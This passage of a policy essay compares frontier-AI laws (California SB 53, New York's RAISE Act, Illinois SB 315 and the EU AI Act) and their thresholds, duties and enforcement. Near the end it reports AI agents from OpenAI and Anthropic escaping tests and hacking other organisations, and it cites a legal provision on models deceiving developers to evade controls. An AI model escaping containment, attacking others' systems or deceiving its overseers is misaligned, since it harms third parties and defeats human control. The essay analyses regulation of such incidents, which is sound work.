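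A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and it would be hard to hide in an industry with so few frontier developers. SB 1047 had a similar safeguard, which required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

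Smaller companies may build dangerous models too, which is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if such models become common, though they think frontier developers would still need their own rules.

Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by about mid-2027 anyone may be able to download a model that can attack networks as well as the ones the UK institute tested. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December.

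So the objection is strong, but lowering the spending threshold would do little to meet it. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is Amazon's, and Amazon's spending is far above any plausible threshold. The best open-weight model overall comes from China, where American regulators have little power. Rules on frontier developers can still give everyone else some warning. If a developer has to report a model's new ability to attack networks, companies have a few months to fix their software before the same ability is freely available. Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who built the attacker's model.

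### The laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and still took no account of where people use a model, so he could evidently accept both features in a milder law. The main addition to the trigger was revenue. An early version set the revenue threshold for the heavier duties at $100 million a year, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the final version raised it to $500 million.

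New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The first version covered "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That provision could have covered some small but capable models that a compute threshold misses, but the amendments removed it. Illinois adopted the same compute threshold in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

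The combined trigger leaves two gaps. A model like o1-mini falls below the compute threshold, even if its developer is very large. A laboratory that spends billions but sells almost nothing has only the lighter duties, however powerful its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover both cases.

California conceded much more on developers' duties. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down, and penalties based on computing costs. SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum for the safety plan that large developers must publish. A company could write that it does almost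 nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a promise by publishing a new plan.

SB 53 is also weaker on incidents like case (c). SB 1047 would have required developers to report unrequested model behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. DLA Piper (2025) notes that it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that escaped and wiped another company's servers might meet neither condition, so the developer might not have to report this as an incident unless the damage was catastrophic.

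These concessions made the law easier to pass. Leading AI companies did not publicly oppose SB 53 and some supported it, according to Mintz (2025). John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency is only useful if somebody can check what the companies publish. Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices (Dunne 2026). An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but that does not help much if the plan promises very little.

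## How does the EU AI Act combine both, and how have the two sides judged it?

The American laws on frontier models leave hiring, lending and similar uses to other statutes. The European Union put rules on models and rules on uses into one law, the AI Act of 2024, although it had first planned to regulate only uses.

### How a law about uses acquired rules on models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, set detailed conditions for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and required chatbots to identify themselves as machines. Almost everything else stayed free of new duties. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models. If one company built such a model with no particular purpose in mind and another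 turned it into a hiring tool, all the duties fell on the second company.

National governments, which amend and approve EU laws through the Council, tried to fill this gap in 2022. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) describes their draft, which would have made developers of general-purpose AI meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The original proposal had set much the same requirements for high-risk uses.

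OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties for "foundation models", its name for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to check their training data, register each model in an EU database, and identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Parliament's text had no compute threshold and also covered open-weight models.

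France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that leaked in November 2023. They argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI, so the Act should regulate those rather than the technology. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

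The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose models, but most of these duties were light, and the heavy ones applied only to the most capable models. The three governments' codes became a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the binding duties. Neither the Council's nor Parliament's official position had included the compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

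### The two halves of the Act

The rules on uses begin with the bans in Article 5, for example on systems that exploit vulnerable people. The next tier covers two groups of high-risk uses. The first is a list of sensitive areas, including hiring, education and credit. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Whoever sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document it, make human oversight possible and write instructions. Whoever deploys it must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee it.

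Articles 51 to 55 put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone uses the models for. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits
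- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers who release a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

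A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception (WilmerHale, *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, test results and reach, and it can amend the threshold.

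This makes the threshold more flexible than California's, which only the legislature can change. It might also be low enough to have covered o1-mini, the small but capable model that critics of compute thresholds cite. If o1-mini had 100 billion parameters, training it on about 17 trillion tokens would have taken 10^25 operations. That amount of data is plausible, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

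### Hiring and hacking under the Act

Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the seller of the hiring product in case (a) will have to check its data for bias and test the product. An annex to the Act lists what the model's developer must tell the seller, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and where its training data came from. Much of this is also on the list of facts that Andreessen Horowitz proposed in 2025. The seller could not tell from any of this information whether the model marks down women's applications, and has to find that out for itself.

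The seller then writes instructions for the employer, who may never deal with the model's developer. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the seller would legally become the model's developer only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations for the invented model. An employer runs a greater risk of taking on another company's duties. If it has an ordinary chatbot rank applicants instead of using the hiring product, Article 25 treats it as the provider of a high-risk system, with the paperwork that requires. Many small firms probably don't know about this rule.

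In case (b), the rules on models matter more. The invented model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes "cyber offence" among these risks. The duty applies even if no single attack causes a fixed sum of damage, unlike the cyberattack part of California's definition of catastrophic risk. But it concerns large-scale risks, so a single theft would not prove that the developer had broken the law.

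### The case that the Act regulates models too much

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought the Council's 2022 draft would not work. He argued that a developer can improve a model in general but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased when someone uses it to grade essays or search legal documents. He added that the draft would burden models that people use only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

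Engler still wanted rules for developers. He proposed that anyone selling a model for a high-risk use should have to hand over the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test the model without limit or remove parts of it, and could fairly take full responsibility for the result. A firm that only rents access pays for every query, which discourages thorough testing.

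This is a good proposal for case (a), and in one respect better than the Act, which gives the seller only documents. A seller can already get much of the benefit by building on an open-weight model. But the proposal now looks dangerous when applied to the most capable models. If every firm that sold hiring software had a copy of a model that could take over a company network, thieves would have many more places to steal it from. Engler conceded that his plan would make malicious use slightly worse, but thought that no intervention on the model could prevent such use.

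Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer reached a similar conclusion in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications, because a developer can't realistically manage the risks of every possible use. They made an exception for discrimination, where they thought some rules could apply to developers because bias often comes from the training data. The final Act addressed much of their criticism. It doesn't require developers of ordinary general-purpose models to manage the risks of every use, and only developers of the most advanced models have to assess risks broadly.

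Meta raised a narrower objection later, in July 2025, when it refused to sign the new Code of Practice. It said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had reason to care about the upper tier. Its largest Llama 3.1 model is open-weight but was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the open-source exemption would not cover a model like it. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Most of the relevant developers signed the Code, according to the European Commission.

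### The case that it regulates models too little

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a statement on general-purpose AI with more than 50 signatories. The signatories argued that some flaws enter a model during development and that nobody can fix them properly at the application stage. They also feared that developers would escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

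The final Act only partly removes that fear. Developers can't disclaim their duties under Articles 53 and 55. But if a company sells a general-purpose chatbot and clearly forbids high-risk uses, Article 25 does not require it to help a customer who uses the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway. The customer would then have a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

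In early 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft Code of Practice let developers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones count.

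The Future Society, a non-profit, complained that the authorities would see a company's safety report only when the model went on the market. The criticism is fair, although the authorities should at least know about the model earlier, because the developer has to notify them once it knows that training will pass the threshold.

Under the Code, developers may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, but in the EU the Commission can reject a developer's judgement and order it to do more.

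### Which half is in force?

The Act began as a law about uses, but most of its rules on high-risk uses don't yet apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the digital omnibus, which changed the timetable:

| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | In force, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
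| High-risk uses in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time. It also makes a generous exception for existing products. If the seller in case (a) puts its hiring product on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the product until someone significantly changes its design. Until then, rejected applicants have to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

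The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. A seller breaks the law if it intends its system for this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council mention safeguards such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, so even a ban on a use can affect how developers train models. This also suggests that Engler was too pessimistic about what developers can do, since a safeguard can be worth having even if some people get around it.

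The rules on models were easier to start enforcing. Their upper tier covers a few dozen companies at most, and a single body, the Commission's AI Office, enforces them. The rules on high-risk uses cover a huge number of sellers and deployers, and need authorities in 27 countries to enforce them. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that use-based rules affect far more people, though the EU might have avoided some of the delay by writing its standards faster.

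Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of their global annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding for a year. Its capacity is modest, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, money and expertise.

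### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The first big test of these powers is a real version of case (c). After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, the AI Office asked both companies for documents. It found what they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

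Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

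The Commission replies that a developer's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This is fairly convincing for a model that the company later sells, because a duty to assess risks before release would mean little if the developer could ignore everything that happened before then. It is less convincing for a model that never leaves the company. That case matters because OpenAI's report, quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in its incident.

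*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a way to include such models. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which can include supplying it for the company's own use. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, adds that a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this reading, a model becomes subject to the Act when the developer's own staff start working with it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

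A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. It would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception under controlled conditions, but not a model that helps engineers build the company's next product. He supports this reading by comparing the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, partly by scale. He admits the comparison is inexact because some purely scientific projects are very large.

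Pistillo's reading has two weaknesses in these cases. First, the Act refers to a company's own use "in the Union", but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. The Commission would probably have to show that staff in Europe used the model or its output, or that the company later sold it there. Second, a model in a test environment may not be in service, even if staff elsewhere in the company already use other versions of it.

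Recital 97 also says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence supports the Commission's position, because it says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals can guide a court's reading of the law but can't override its articles.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act covers. An agent's accidental escape probably doesn't qualify as such testing, even if the agent hacks a real company, because the Act defines it as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system.

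The Commission has taken the view that at least one incident fell under the Act. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If a court agreed, the Commission could fine the company, but its power to withdraw a model from the market would have no effect on a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also shut down the model and switch to another. He suggests that regulators should specify which precautions they can require, such as keeping models off the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.
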